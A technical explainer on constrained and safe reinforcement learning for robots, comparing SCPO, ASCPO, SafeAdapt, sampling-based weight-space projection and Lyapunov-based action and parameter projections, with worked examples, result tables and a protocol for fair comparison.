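State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2023, starts from a version of the problem with one constraint on the expected cost at each time step. They estimate that even if every function were linear, the solving time would grow roughly as $(n+T)^{2.37}$ for $n$ parameters and $T$ steps. SCPO therefore uses a single constraint on the largest cost in the episode, which is within the limit exactly when the cost at every step is.

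CPO's predictions work for costs that add up over an episode, and a maximum is not a sum. SCPO makes it one by recording the running maximum $M_t$, the largest cost before step $t$, and counting only increases:

$$D_0 = c_0, \qquad D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t$$

Suppose a robot's cost at each step is how deep it is in a hazard, and the costs in an episode are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. Starting from zero, the largest cost so far increases by 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0. These increases add up to 0.7, the largest cost in the episode.

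Whether a cost of 0.4 counts as an increase depends on what happened earlier. SCPO therefore adds $M_t$ to the state, and the policy and the critics receive $\hat s_t = (s_t, M_t)$. The constraint becomes

$$J_D(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_t c_t\big] \le w.$$

The expected cost at any single step cannot exceed the expected maximum, so this constraint also keeps the expected cost at each step within $w$. However, the constraint does not count repeated violations. Once the robot has entered a hazard to a depth of 0.7, it can enter again to the same depth without raising the sum.

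### The SCPO update and its bound

SCPO estimates the gradients of the reward and of $J_D$ from episodes of the current policy $\pi_k$. It then updates the parameters as CPO does, including the line search and the recovery step, but uses the predicted maximum instead of the predicted total cost.

This is a constrained trust-region update, not a projection, because it selects the best acceptable parameters instead of those nearest to a proposed update. To get a projection, an engineer could use the gradient of $J_D$ in PCPO's formula, since the linearized limit has the same form.

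The bound for a new policy $\pi$ resembles CPO's, but without a discount factor:

$$J_D(\pi) \le J_D(\pi_k) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[A_D(\hat s_t, a) + 2T\varepsilon_D\, \mathrm{TV}(\hat s_t)\big]$$

The averages cover the same states and actions as in CPO's prediction. $A_D$ and $\varepsilon_D$ are the counterparts of $A_c$ and $\varepsilon_c$ for the increases, and TV is the total variation distance between the two policies.

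The error term contains a factor $T$ and is also summed over $T$ steps, so it grows with the square of the episode length. For 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon_D = 0.01$ and an average distance of 0.01, it is

$$2 \cdot 1000 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 1000 \cdot 0.01 = 200.$$

If no cost exceeds 1, a bound of 200 is useless. The paper's update rule uses a much smaller margin, $2T\varepsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. That margin would be correct if the theorem averaged the changes at the $T$ steps, but the theorem adds them up, so it does not fully support the rule.

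The measured error was much smaller than the worst case. For a point robot among eight hazards, Zhao and colleagues compared the predicted limit on the expected maximum with the true expected maximum, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The prediction was sometimes too low early in training, but then stayed about 0.001 above the true value.

Most training targets for the $J_D$ critic are zero, because all increases are zero after the largest cost of an episode has occurred. SCPO discards enough zero targets to leave equal numbers of zero and non-zero targets. On a drone task, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Repeating the non-zero targets instead did not help.

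### Why a limit on the expected maximum permits violations

Let $X$ be the largest cost in an episode and $L > 0$ the physical limit that it should not exceed. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(X \ge L) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{L}.$$

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and SCPO keeps the expected maximum at or below 0.10. The right-hand side can then be as high as 1, which rules out nothing. Two policies illustrate how little the constraint demands:

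- One policy has a largest cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 1.0 in the other 10%. Its expected maximum is 0.10, although one episode in ten exceeds the limit tenfold.
- Another has a largest cost of 0.101 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its expected maximum is just under 0.10, yet almost every episode breaks the limit.

To ensure that at most 5% of episodes reach the limit, the engineer would have to set $w = 0.005$, one twentieth of $L$. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum equals the probability of a violation in the episode, so $w$ limits that probability directly.

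Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their tests, the strictest possible value. But a zero limit on total cost allows exactly the same policies, so any advantage of SCPO over CPO in this setting must come from how training estimates and reduces the cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations can still occur in operation.

### ASCPO: adding the variance

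Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, present a successor, ASCPO, that aims to keep $X$ within the limit with high probability. It adds a multiple of the variance $V$ to the expected maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + kV \le w$$

A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a probability. For any $t > 0$, the chance that $X$ exceeds its mean by more than $t$ is at most $V/(V + t^2)$. With $t = kV$, this becomes

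$$P(X > w) \le \frac{1}{1 + k^2 V}.$$

For $V = 0.01$, 95% confidence requires $k^2V = 19$, so $k$ is about 43.6. The expected maximum must then be at least 0.436 below $w$.

The confidence depends on $V$, which changes during training. If $V$ falls to 0.0001 and $k$ stays at 43.6, the guaranteed confidence drops to 16%. The margin $kV$ is then less than half a standard deviation, and with a normal distribution a third of the episodes could exceed the limit. The theorem therefore assumes that the variance never falls below a positive value $\psi$, which gives a confidence of $1 - 1/(1 + k^2\psi)$. A margin of $k$ standard deviations would avoid this assumption, because the same inequality then gives a confidence of $1 - 1/(1 + k^2)$ for any variance.

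ASCPO also has to predict the variance of a policy that has not yet run. It splits the variance into two parts and bounds each of them using data from the current policy:

- the average variance among episodes that start in the same state
- the variance of the average outcome between different starting states

If two starting positions are equally likely, and the largest cost is always 0.2 from one and always 0 from the other, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.01.

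The printed proof has a gap. One term that should bound an error from above is proportional to $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the horizon in steps, so it is negative whenever $h > 1$. Changing the sign would not repair the proof, because the discounted version of the term has the factor $(\gamma - \gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by treating some terms of the bound as tunable settings, replacing maxima over states with averages, and linearizing the result. The update is again a trust-region step with a line search.

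The experiments set $w$ to zero. Since costs are never negative, $\mathbb{E}[X] + kV \le 0$ requires a variance of zero, but the theorem assumes a positive variance. The experiments therefore show how well the algorithm works in practice but do not test its guarantee.

The variance term appears to help. In one comparison of seven algorithms, including SCPO, ASCPO had the lowest average cost per episode after 6 million training steps on four robot tasks, and its highest-cost episodes also had low costs. The critic predicts how much the maximum cost will still increase, which can only fall during an episode, so the implementation also penalizes the critic whenever its predictions rise. This penalty made the cost approach zero faster.

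### Certifying a box of parameters

SCPO and ASCPO estimate safety from sampled episodes. If an engineer can list the states and the unsafe actions in each, a computer can instead prove that a whole region of policy parameters is safe.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use this approach for an agent that has learned one task safely and now has to learn another. Further training could make the agent forget how to avoid the dangers of the original task. Their method, SafeAdapt, prevents this in three stages:

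1. The engineer supplies a function that labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions there.
2. The program computes a box around the current parameters, $\theta_i - \alpha_i \le \theta'_i \le \theta_i + \alpha_i$ for each parameter $i$, in which every policy chooses a safe action in every listed state.
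3. The agent trains on the new task with any gradient-based algorithm. After each gradient step, SafeAdapt clips every parameter to its range in the box.

Clipping each parameter separately gives the nearest point in the box, so the last stage is a literal parameter projection.

Suppose there is one listed state with one safe and one unsafe action. The policy has two parameters, which are the scores of the two actions, and it takes the action with the higher score. The safe action has a score of 1.0 and the unsafe one 0.4. In a box with half-width $\alpha$, the safe score is at least $1.0 - \alpha$ and the unsafe score at most $0.4 + \alpha$. The safe action always wins if

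$$1.0 - \alpha > 0.4 + \alpha,$$

so any half-width below 0.3 is safe. With $\alpha = 0.29$, the safe score can range from 0.71 to 1.29 and the unsafe score from 0.11 to 0.69. If training on the new task moves the parameters to $(0.6, 0.9)$, clipping returns $(0.71, 0.69)$, and the safe action still wins by 0.02.

The box leaves out many safe parameters. The scores $(2.0, 1.0)$, for example, also favour the safe action but lie far outside the box. SafeAdapt maximizes the sum of $\log \alpha_i$, which is equivalent to maximizing the box's volume.

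### Interval bounds for a network

In a real network, the scores depend on thousands of weights. SafeAdapt finds the range of each score with interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest possible values of every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and adds a bias between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output lies between 1.7 and 2.3. If the next layer multiplies that output by a weight between −0.6 and −0.4, the result lies between −1.38 and −0.68.

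These ranges are always wide enough to be valid, but they can be much wider than necessary because the calculation ignores dependencies. Suppose the unsafe action's score is the neuron's output $h$ and the safe action's score is $h + 0.5$. The safe action always scores 0.5 higher, but its interval of 2.2 to 2.8 overlaps the unsafe action's interval of 1.7 to 2.3, so comparing the intervals alone cannot certify the box. The problem grows with the depth of the network. Anisimov and colleagues note that tighter methods exist but require more computation.

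SafeAdapt needs a smooth safety test to choose the half-widths by gradient methods. It converts the scores into action probabilities and requires the safe actions' total probability to exceed $m/(m+1)$ in every listed state, where $m$ is the largest number of safe actions in any of them. If $m = 3$, the total must exceed 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/4, so the most likely action is safe.

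The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if one safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe actions have 0.1875 each, the safe action is the most probable but falls short of the required 1/2. SafeAdapt can raise the probability of the highest-scoring action by multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1, which doesn't change which action is most probable.

### SafeAdapt on grid worlds

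Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones, whose positions also change between tasks. The researchers trained the original policy until it chose a safe action in every listed state, and then computed the box.

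They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered in the original task. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. Frozen Lake has a maximum reward of 1.

| Grid | Method | Listed states with a safe action, original task | Safe episodes, original task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | PPO | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
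| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | PPO | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

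On the 4×4 lake, PPO chose unsafe actions in only 12% of the listed states, but that made 90% of its episodes unsafe. In Poisoned Apple, PPO would have chosen unsafe actions in 7% of the listed states, but all its episodes were safe because it never visited those states. An agent that started elsewhere might reach them, and SafeAdapt's guarantee covers every starting position.

The box can also exclude the parameters that the new task needs. On the 8×8 Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt failed to reach the new goal in 12% of cases. The certificate covers only safety, so reward on the original task can also fall. In Frozen Lake, the state includes a label for the current task, so one network can learn different behaviour for each task. Poisoned Apple has no such label, and SafeAdapt's reward on the original task there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with PPO.

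The guarantee has several limits:

- The program must list every state that has an unsafe action. This is possible on a grid but not for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.
- The labels look one step ahead. For the cart on its track, the engineer would have to label an action as unsafe if it leaves the control-invariant set. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a safety filter that looks further ahead.
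- The policy must take the action with the highest score. An agent that samples actions at random, as PPO does during training, can still choose an unsafe one.
- The certificate applies only to the original task. While the agent learns where the new holes are, it can fall into them.
- The original policy must already be safe, because otherwise there is no box to compute.

When these conditions hold, the agent needs no safety layer in the original task, and every policy produced during the new training stays safe in that task.

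### Testing updates before accepting them

If an engineer cannot list all states but can simulate the system, the training algorithm can measure the safety of parameters directly. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* describes such a method. The paper also calls its method SCPO, but it is unrelated to the SCPO that constrains the maximum cost.

Training starts from a backup controller known to be safe. A neural network adds a correction to the backup's action, and its last layer starts at zero, so the first policy matches the backup. Each later policy must pass a set of test episodes. These give one or more scores $g(\theta)$, which are zero or negative if the policy is safe. The algorithm doesn't need the gradients of these scores, only their values.

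Let $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ be the update that the training algorithm wants to make. The method stores this update and several recent ones, $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$, with the scores $g_1, \dots, g_m$ measured after each. It then looks for the combination $\Delta = \sum_i \xi_i \Delta_i$ nearest to $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ that satisfies

$$\Big(1 - \sum_i \xi_i\Big) g(\theta) + \sum_i \xi_i\, g_i + \frac{\ell}{2}\Big(\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + \sum_i |\xi_i|\,\lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2\Big) \le 0.$$

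The terms before $\ell/2$ estimate the new score linearly from measured values. The rest is a safety margin for curvature. This margin is large enough if, within a small radius, the true score differs from its linear approximation by at most $\tfrac{\ell}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, as the method assumes.

Suppose the current score is −0.5 and the only stored update is $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$, which has length 1 and a measured score of 0.1, so it is unsafe. With $\ell = 0.2$, the condition for taking a fraction $\xi$ of the update is

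$$-0.5(1 - \xi) + 0.1\,\xi + 0.1(\xi^2 + \xi) \le 0,$$

which allows $\xi$ up to about 0.65. Without the margin, the method would take 83% of the update.

The margin can shorten an update even when tests have shown the update to be safe. In this example, an update with a measured score of −0.1 would still fail the condition at full length, because the margin at that length is 0.2.

The problem has one unknown per stored update, so its size does not depend on the number of network weights. It always has a solution, because $\xi = 0$ leaves the current safe policy unchanged.

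The constant $\ell$ is hard to calculate for a neural network, so the method estimates it from the stored updates. It then tests the projected policy and, if any score is positive, increases $\ell$, repeats the projection and tests again. Each accepted policy has therefore passed the tests, and by induction every policy in the sequence is safe in the tested episodes.

The method's guarantee covers only the policies it accepts, and only in the situations it tests. To obtain the scores, it also has to run the unprojected updates, some of which are unsafe, so the test episodes should run in a simulator. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* recommends testing a selected set of dangerous scenarios instead of checking every state, and leaves the design of this set to future work.

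In the first of the paper's two small experiments, a network had to fit a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, limits that the curve exceeds in places. The method checked the output at 64 points. The trained network followed the curve where allowed, levelled off at the limits and broke neither. Training with a penalty for violations did not keep the output strictly within the limits, even though it could use the gradient of the constraint.

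The second experiment used a system much like the cart on its track, with limits on position, velocity and acceleration. The network had to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, which failed to bring the system safely to rest from many starting states. With the projection, the policy moved closer to the expert's behaviour but could still reach the target from the states where the backup controller could.

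Neither experiment involved a robot with many joints or a policy trained for reward. The projection is also limited to combining updates that training has already proposed. If all of them lead towards the limit, the policy may stop improving even if a safe improvement exists in another direction.

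## Comparing both projections on the same tasks

A direct comparison has to enforce the same limit with both projections. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum et al., 2019) does this for a limit on expected cost, $J_c$. This limit suits parameter projection because $J_c$ is a property of the whole policy. A safety layer handles one state at a time, so it needs the limit on total cost restated as a condition on the action in each state.

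### Dividing a budget among the states

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and control engineers use such functions to analyse stability. Here, $L(s) \ge 0$ is a ceiling on the discounted cost that the agent may still incur from state $s$ onwards. A policy $\pi$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$L(s_0) \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')] \le L(s) \;\text{ for every state } s$$

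Under the second condition, the cost in the current state plus the discounted ceiling in the next one must fit under the current ceiling. Applying it at $s_0$, then at $s_1$ and so on gives

$$L(s_0) \;\ge\; c(s_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s_1)] \;\ge\; c(s_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s_1)] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[L(s_2)] \;\ge\; \dots$$

The term containing $L$ is never negative, so the costs alone add up to at most $L(s_0)$. The policy therefore stays within its budget, because $J_c(\pi) \le L(s_0) \le d$.

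To construct $L$, the algorithm starts from the current policy $\pi_k$, which must be within its budget. Let $V_c(s)$ be the expected future cost of $\pi_k$ from state $s$. Adding the unused budget gives $L(s) = V_c(s) + d - J_c(\pi_k)$, which equals $d$ at the start. Substituting this into the second condition leaves a limit on the cost advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s, a)\big] \le \kappa, \qquad \kappa = (1-\gamma)\,\big(d - J_c(\pi_k)\big)$$

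Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the budget is 10 and the current policy has an expected cost of 8. The allowance $\kappa$ is then $0.05 \cdot 2 = 0.1$ in every state. Even if the new policy uses the full allowance at every step, the extra cost adds up to $0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = 2$, which equals the unused budget.

An equal allowance excludes some policies that would meet the budget. For example, a policy with a cost advantage of 0.3 in one rarely visited state and zero everywhere else fails the condition, even if its expected cost barely rises. Chow and colleagues also describe an uneven allowance that assigns the whole unused budget to the least-visited state. If the agent makes 0.5 discounted visits to that state on average, the allowance is 4 there and zero elsewhere. Their practical algorithms use the equal allowance.

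### The allowance as an action projection

For a policy that outputs one definite action per state, the layer compares each proposal $\hat a$ with the current policy's action $a_k = \pi_k(s)$. A learned cost critic supplies the slope $g(s)$ of the expected future cost with respect to the action at $a_k$. The layer then solves

$$\min_a\; \tfrac12 \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s)^\top (a - a_k) \le \kappa.$$

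The optimality conditions give the same closed form as for the layer of Dalal and colleagues, with the cost critic as the constraint model:

$$a^* = \hat a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top(\hat a - a_k) - \kappa}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

Chow and colleagues print $a^* = \hat a + \lambda g(s)$, but the correction $\lambda g(s)$ should be subtracted. Suppose the action has one component, the current policy would choose 0.2, the new one proposes 0.8, and $g = 0.5$. The proposal would raise the expected cost by $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.3$. If the allowed rise is 0.1, then $\lambda = (0.3 - 0.1)/0.5^2 = 0.8$. Subtracting the correction gives an action of 0.4 and a rise of 0.1, which meets the limit. Adding it gives an action of 1.2 and a rise of 0.5, which is worse than making no correction.

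The layer needs the previous policy and the cost critic whenever it corrects an action. If the policy samples actions from a normal distribution, the layer has to project the standard deviation as well as the mean.

### The allowance as a parameter projection

A parameter projection has to find one $\theta$ that respects the allowance in every state. Near the current parameters $\theta_k$, this requires

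$$(\theta - \theta_k)^\top\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_c(s, a)\big] \le \kappa \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Chow and colleagues avoid checking infinitely many states by replacing the conditions with a single one, which averages the left-hand side over sampled states. They average rather than enforce only the worst state's condition because a maximum over states is not differentiable everywhere, which can make training unstable.

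Dividing the averaged condition by $1 - \gamma$ and inserting the definition of $\kappa$ gives

$$J_c(\pi_k) + g_c^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le d,$$

where $g_c$ is the cost gradient from PCPO. This is the same linearized limit that CPO and PCPO use, so averaging removes the separate conditions that the Lyapunov function provided. In the PPO version, a penalty on KL divergence replaces the trust region. The exact solution is then an ordinary reward step followed by a projection in the approximate KL distance, as in the KL version of PCPO. The penalty weight sets the length of the reward step.

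Suppose two states each have an allowance of 0.1, and an update changes the expected cost by +0.3 in the first and −0.3 in the second. The average change is zero, so the update passes, although the first state exceeds its allowance by 0.2.

The effect of this on an expected-cost limit depends on how often the new policy visits each state. If it visits both equally often, its expected cost stays at 8. If 80% of its discounted visits are to the first state, the average change is $0.8 \cdot 0.3 - 0.2 \cdot 0.3 = 0.18$, and the expected cost rises to $8 + 0.18/0.05 = 11.6$, above the budget of 10. The expected cost stays within the budget only if the first state receives at most two thirds of the visits. Enforcing the condition in each state would have kept the expected cost within the budget for any pattern of visits, whereas the averaged condition relies on updates small enough to leave the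 pattern almost unchanged.

Averaging is always a mistake when a constraint must hold in every state. If a valve could withstand a pressure rise of at most 0.1 in each state, the first state would break the valve however rarely the agent visited it.

### A layer that enforces a budget

The action projection of Chow and colleagues checks every action but does not enforce a limit at every step. For example, the warehouse robot with $\theta = 0.6$ has a budget of 5 violations, and its current policy uses up exactly that budget, so $\kappa = 0$. The current policy's actions never raise its expected cost, so the projection leaves all of them unchanged, including a speed of 3.6 m/s where the limit is 2 m/s.

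Action projection enforces a safety limit at every step only if the constraint it projects onto is a per-step limit. An engineer who reads that a system "projects every action onto a safe set" should therefore ask how that set is defined.

The budget guarantee also requires that the initial policy be within budget, the critic be accurate, and the linear approximation hold. To deal with errors, Chow and colleagues suggest a recovery update like CPO's and a budget set slightly below the real one.

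### Results on four simulated tasks

Chow and colleagues combined each projection with both DDPG and PPO and ran every combination ten times with different random seeds.

| Task | Source of reward | Cost | Longest episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Running | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Running in a wide circle | 1 per step outside a central strip | 65 steps | 7 |
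| Point-Gather | Collecting apples | Bombs collected | 15 steps | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | Collecting apples | Bombs collected | 500 steps | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

If the costs are simply added up, the budget for HalfCheetah-Safe lets the robot exceed its speed limit on a quarter of all steps.

Both projections soon brought the cost below the budget and kept it there. DDPG and PPO without constraints exceeded the budget, and a method with an adaptive penalty fluctuated around it. Action projection often learned faster and had fewer violations than parameter projection. On Point-Circle with DDPG, the penalty method earned much more reward than either projection but broke the limit more often.

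Chow and colleagues suggest that action projection makes less conservative updates and gives smoother gradients. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the warehouse example, where lowering $\theta$ to make one state safe slowed the robot in every state, while a layer corrected the action only in states that needed it.

Several details limit what the comparison can prove:

- The printed pseudocode for parameter projection ends with the same safety layer as the pseudocode for action projection. If the experiments followed it, they compared a layer alone with a layer plus parameter projection.
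- The pseudocode for action projection updates $\theta$ without the Jacobian of the layer, although the main text describes training through the layer. This choice affects action aliasing.
- The baseline called CPO is the paper's own parameter projection with PPO. It lacks CPO's line search, so the paper contains no independent result for CPO.
- Each method used the best settings from its own search, and the results appear as learning curves without a table of final values.
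- The budgets for the two Gather tasks differ between DDPG and PPO. On Ant-Gather, the budget of 10 exceeds the 8 bombs placed at the start, so it could be broken only if a bomb can count more than once.

### Robot navigation

The navigation task was harder because the sensors and motors were noisy and the robot saw only part of its surroundings. The robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away, using distance measurements in 64 directions and the goal's relative position. The cost added up the robot's speed whenever it came within a set distance of an obstacle, so the robot was allowed to touch a wall gently but not to ram it.

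Across 50 runs, every method, including both projections, ended with an average cost above the threshold. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critics, randomness in the task and a threshold that was too strict. Both projections are derived to keep the cost within the threshold, but the result shows that this guarantee offers little protection when its assumptions fail.

The two projections still had higher success rates than plain DDPG and the penalty method. Success meant reaching the goal before using up the collision budget. The projections kept this advantage in a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away, although every method succeeded less often as the distance grew.

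Chow and colleagues then ran the policy with action projection on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot travelled 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and around people, and avoided the obstacles. It wobbled more than it had in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stayed still. They did not run parameter projection on the real robot, so this test does not show which projection transfers better.

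### Learned safety layers against CPO, PCPO and SCPO

In a larger comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO, the method that limits the expected maximum cost of an episode, against eight other algorithms on 14 tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal. The cost was the robot's depth inside a hazard, or 1 for each step in contact with a pillar. All constrained methods had a cost limit of zero.

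Two of the algorithms added a safety layer to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends. One used the linear constraint model of Dalal and colleagues. The other, the unrolling safety layer, adjusted each action in up to 20 small steps, stopping once a learned critic rated it safe. Both trained without the safety layer for the first third of the run to collect data for their models.

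The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training, then the average cost per 1,000 steps over all of training. Each number is averaged over two random seeds, and each task has eight hazards or pillars.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with linear layer | PCPO | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, pillars | 3.48 / 21.2 | 1.53 / 7.4 | 6.63 / 21.9 | 0.57 / 16.6 | 0.26 / 2.4 |
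| Drone, hazards | 0.46 / 5.7 | 0.16 / 2.2 | 0.52 / 2.7 | 0.69 / 4.1 | 0.05 / 1.2 |
| Point robot, hazards | 0.54 / 7.1 | 0.87 / 7.1 | 0.38 / 5.2 | 0.29 / 4.1 | 0.14 / 2.0 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 0.48 / 6.7 | 9.60 / 31.6 | 0.74 / 6.3 | 0.42 / 4.5 | 0.15 / 3.0 |
| Ant, hazards | 0.19 / 8.4 | 4.13 / 51.0 | 0.10 / 5.9 | 0.13 / 6.6 | 0.03 / 2.1 |
| Walker, hazards | 0.33 / 9.6 | 0.99 / 20.4 | 0.20 / 7.4 | 0.18 / 6.9 | 0.05 / 2.9 |

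By both measures, the linear layer had a lower cost than PCPO on all six tasks with pillars or a drone and a higher cost on the other eight. On the swimmer and the ant, its cost per episode was about 20 times that of unprotected TRPO. Rewards differed little between the methods. SCPO had the lowest cost per step on all 14 tasks, but that cost never reached zero.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the layer's failures to its linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. That fits the swimmer, the ant and the walker, whose joints move in complicated ways, but it explains the point robot less well. With a single hazard, the point robot had a cost of 11.7 per episode with the layer, compared with 0.7 for TRPO, yet the layer helped the same robot among pillars. There were only two seeds, so one failed run could account for much of this difference.

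The set-up may also have hurt the layer's performance. Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for a measured quantity that changes gradually, such as the distance to a wall, and enforced stricter limits than the task's own. The hazard cost is zero outside a hazard, so records from there contain no information about which actions bring the robot closer to one. The pillar cost has the same weakness, but the layer still helped with pillars.

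The unrolling safety layer avoided the large failures but gave little protection on most tasks. Its cost per 1,000 steps was 8.3 on the ant and 9.5 on the walker, almost the same as for plain TRPO. The whole-training figures for both layers include the period when they were switched off.

SCPO works without a safety layer, but Zhao and colleagues strongly recommend adding an explicit safety monitor when deploying its policies in safety-critical applications.

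### A filter with access to a simulator

*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the action filter much better information. Before each action, the filter gets the next state from a simulator and projects the proposed action onto the actions that keep a safety index low enough. The index combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach, so the filter can react before a collision becomes unavoidable.

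Their algorithm, S-3PO, uses this filter only during training and teaches the policy to act safely without it. At each step, the simulator calculates how much worse the index would have become without the correction. S-3PO treats this difference as an imaginary cost and uses SCPO's update to limit its expected maximum, so the agent can learn from violations that the filter prevented.

Sun and colleagues compared S-3PO with TRPO plus the filter and with several algorithms that had no filter. After every 30,000 training steps, they tested the policies for 10,000 steps with the filter off. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training, again for two seeds.

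| Task | PCPO | SCPO | TRPO, filter on | TRPO, filter off | S-3PO, filter on | S-3PO, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 pillars | 6.63 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

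In the task with eight pillars, removing the filter raised TRPO's cost tenfold. The filter had intervened on 35% of TRPO's steps at the end of training, compared with 2% of S-3PO's. S-3PO gave up some reward for its lower cost, earning 2.03 per episode with the filter off, while TRPO earned 2.62.

The paper describes training with S-3PO as free of violations, but its results do not quite support this. On the pillar task, the cost over all of training was 0.0002 per step. Each step in contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost, so roughly 1,200 of the 6 million steps involved contact. On the walker, violations still occurred at the end of training despite the filter. The proof behind the filter assumes wheeled motion, very short time steps and at most one critical obstacle at a time. Legged robots and crowded arenas do not satisfy these assumptions.

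PCPO and SCPO could not query a simulator, so their higher costs do not show that parameter updates are inferior. The accuracy of the layer's model seems to matter more than whether actions or parameters are projected. With a learned linear model, the layer performed worse than PCPO on more than half of the tasks. With a simulator that matched the test environment, the filter reduced TRPO's cost below PCPO's on four of the five tasks in the table. The results of Yun and colleagues, whose layer used the exact equations of motion, also suggest this.

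### How to run a fair comparison

An engineer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the procedure before training starts:

1. Define a violation in physical terms, such as contact with a pillar, and use the same code to count violations for every method. The cost or safety index that a method uses internally may measure something else.
2. Give all methods the same prior knowledge. In their paper on ASCPO, Zhao and colleagues list learned dynamics among the prior knowledge that methods with an action projection rely on. If the layer learns from 100,000 recorded steps, the parameter method should be able to train its cost critic on the same records. If the layer may query a simulator, the parameter method should be able to test its updates there.
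3. Count all data and all violations, including those from a warm-up period. In the SCPO tests on the simpler robots, the warm-up without a layer took 2 million of 6 million steps.
4. Train four versions of the agent: one without protection, one with the layer, one with parameter projection and one with both. This separates the effects that the pseudocode of Chow and colleagues mixes.
5. Allow every method the same number of trials for tuning. Then train each with at least ten new random seeds and report every run, so that a single failure is visible.
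6. In a simulator, test each finished policy with the layer on and off, from the same starting states. For a policy that trained without a layer, this means adding one for the test.
7. Repeat the tests with changed dynamics, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. A layer that uses the simulator's own equations has an advantage that it will lose on a real machine.

No single number is enough to compare the results. The engineer should record at least the following:

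| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Share of steps with a violation | Does not depend on the length of the episodes |
| Share of episodes with any violation | Gives the risk of a single run of the task |
| Cost of the worst episode and of the worst 10% | Averages can hide rare, severe failures |
| Total reward and length of episodes | A robot that stands still may break no limit |
| Share of steps corrected, and size of corrections | Shows how far the policy depends on the layer |
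| Median and longest delay per action | A late action can be as dangerous as a wrong one |

The first two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a test has 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each and contains 1,000 violations, which is 1% of all steps. If all the violations occur in one episode, 99% of the episodes are safe, but if each episode has ten violations, no episode is safe.

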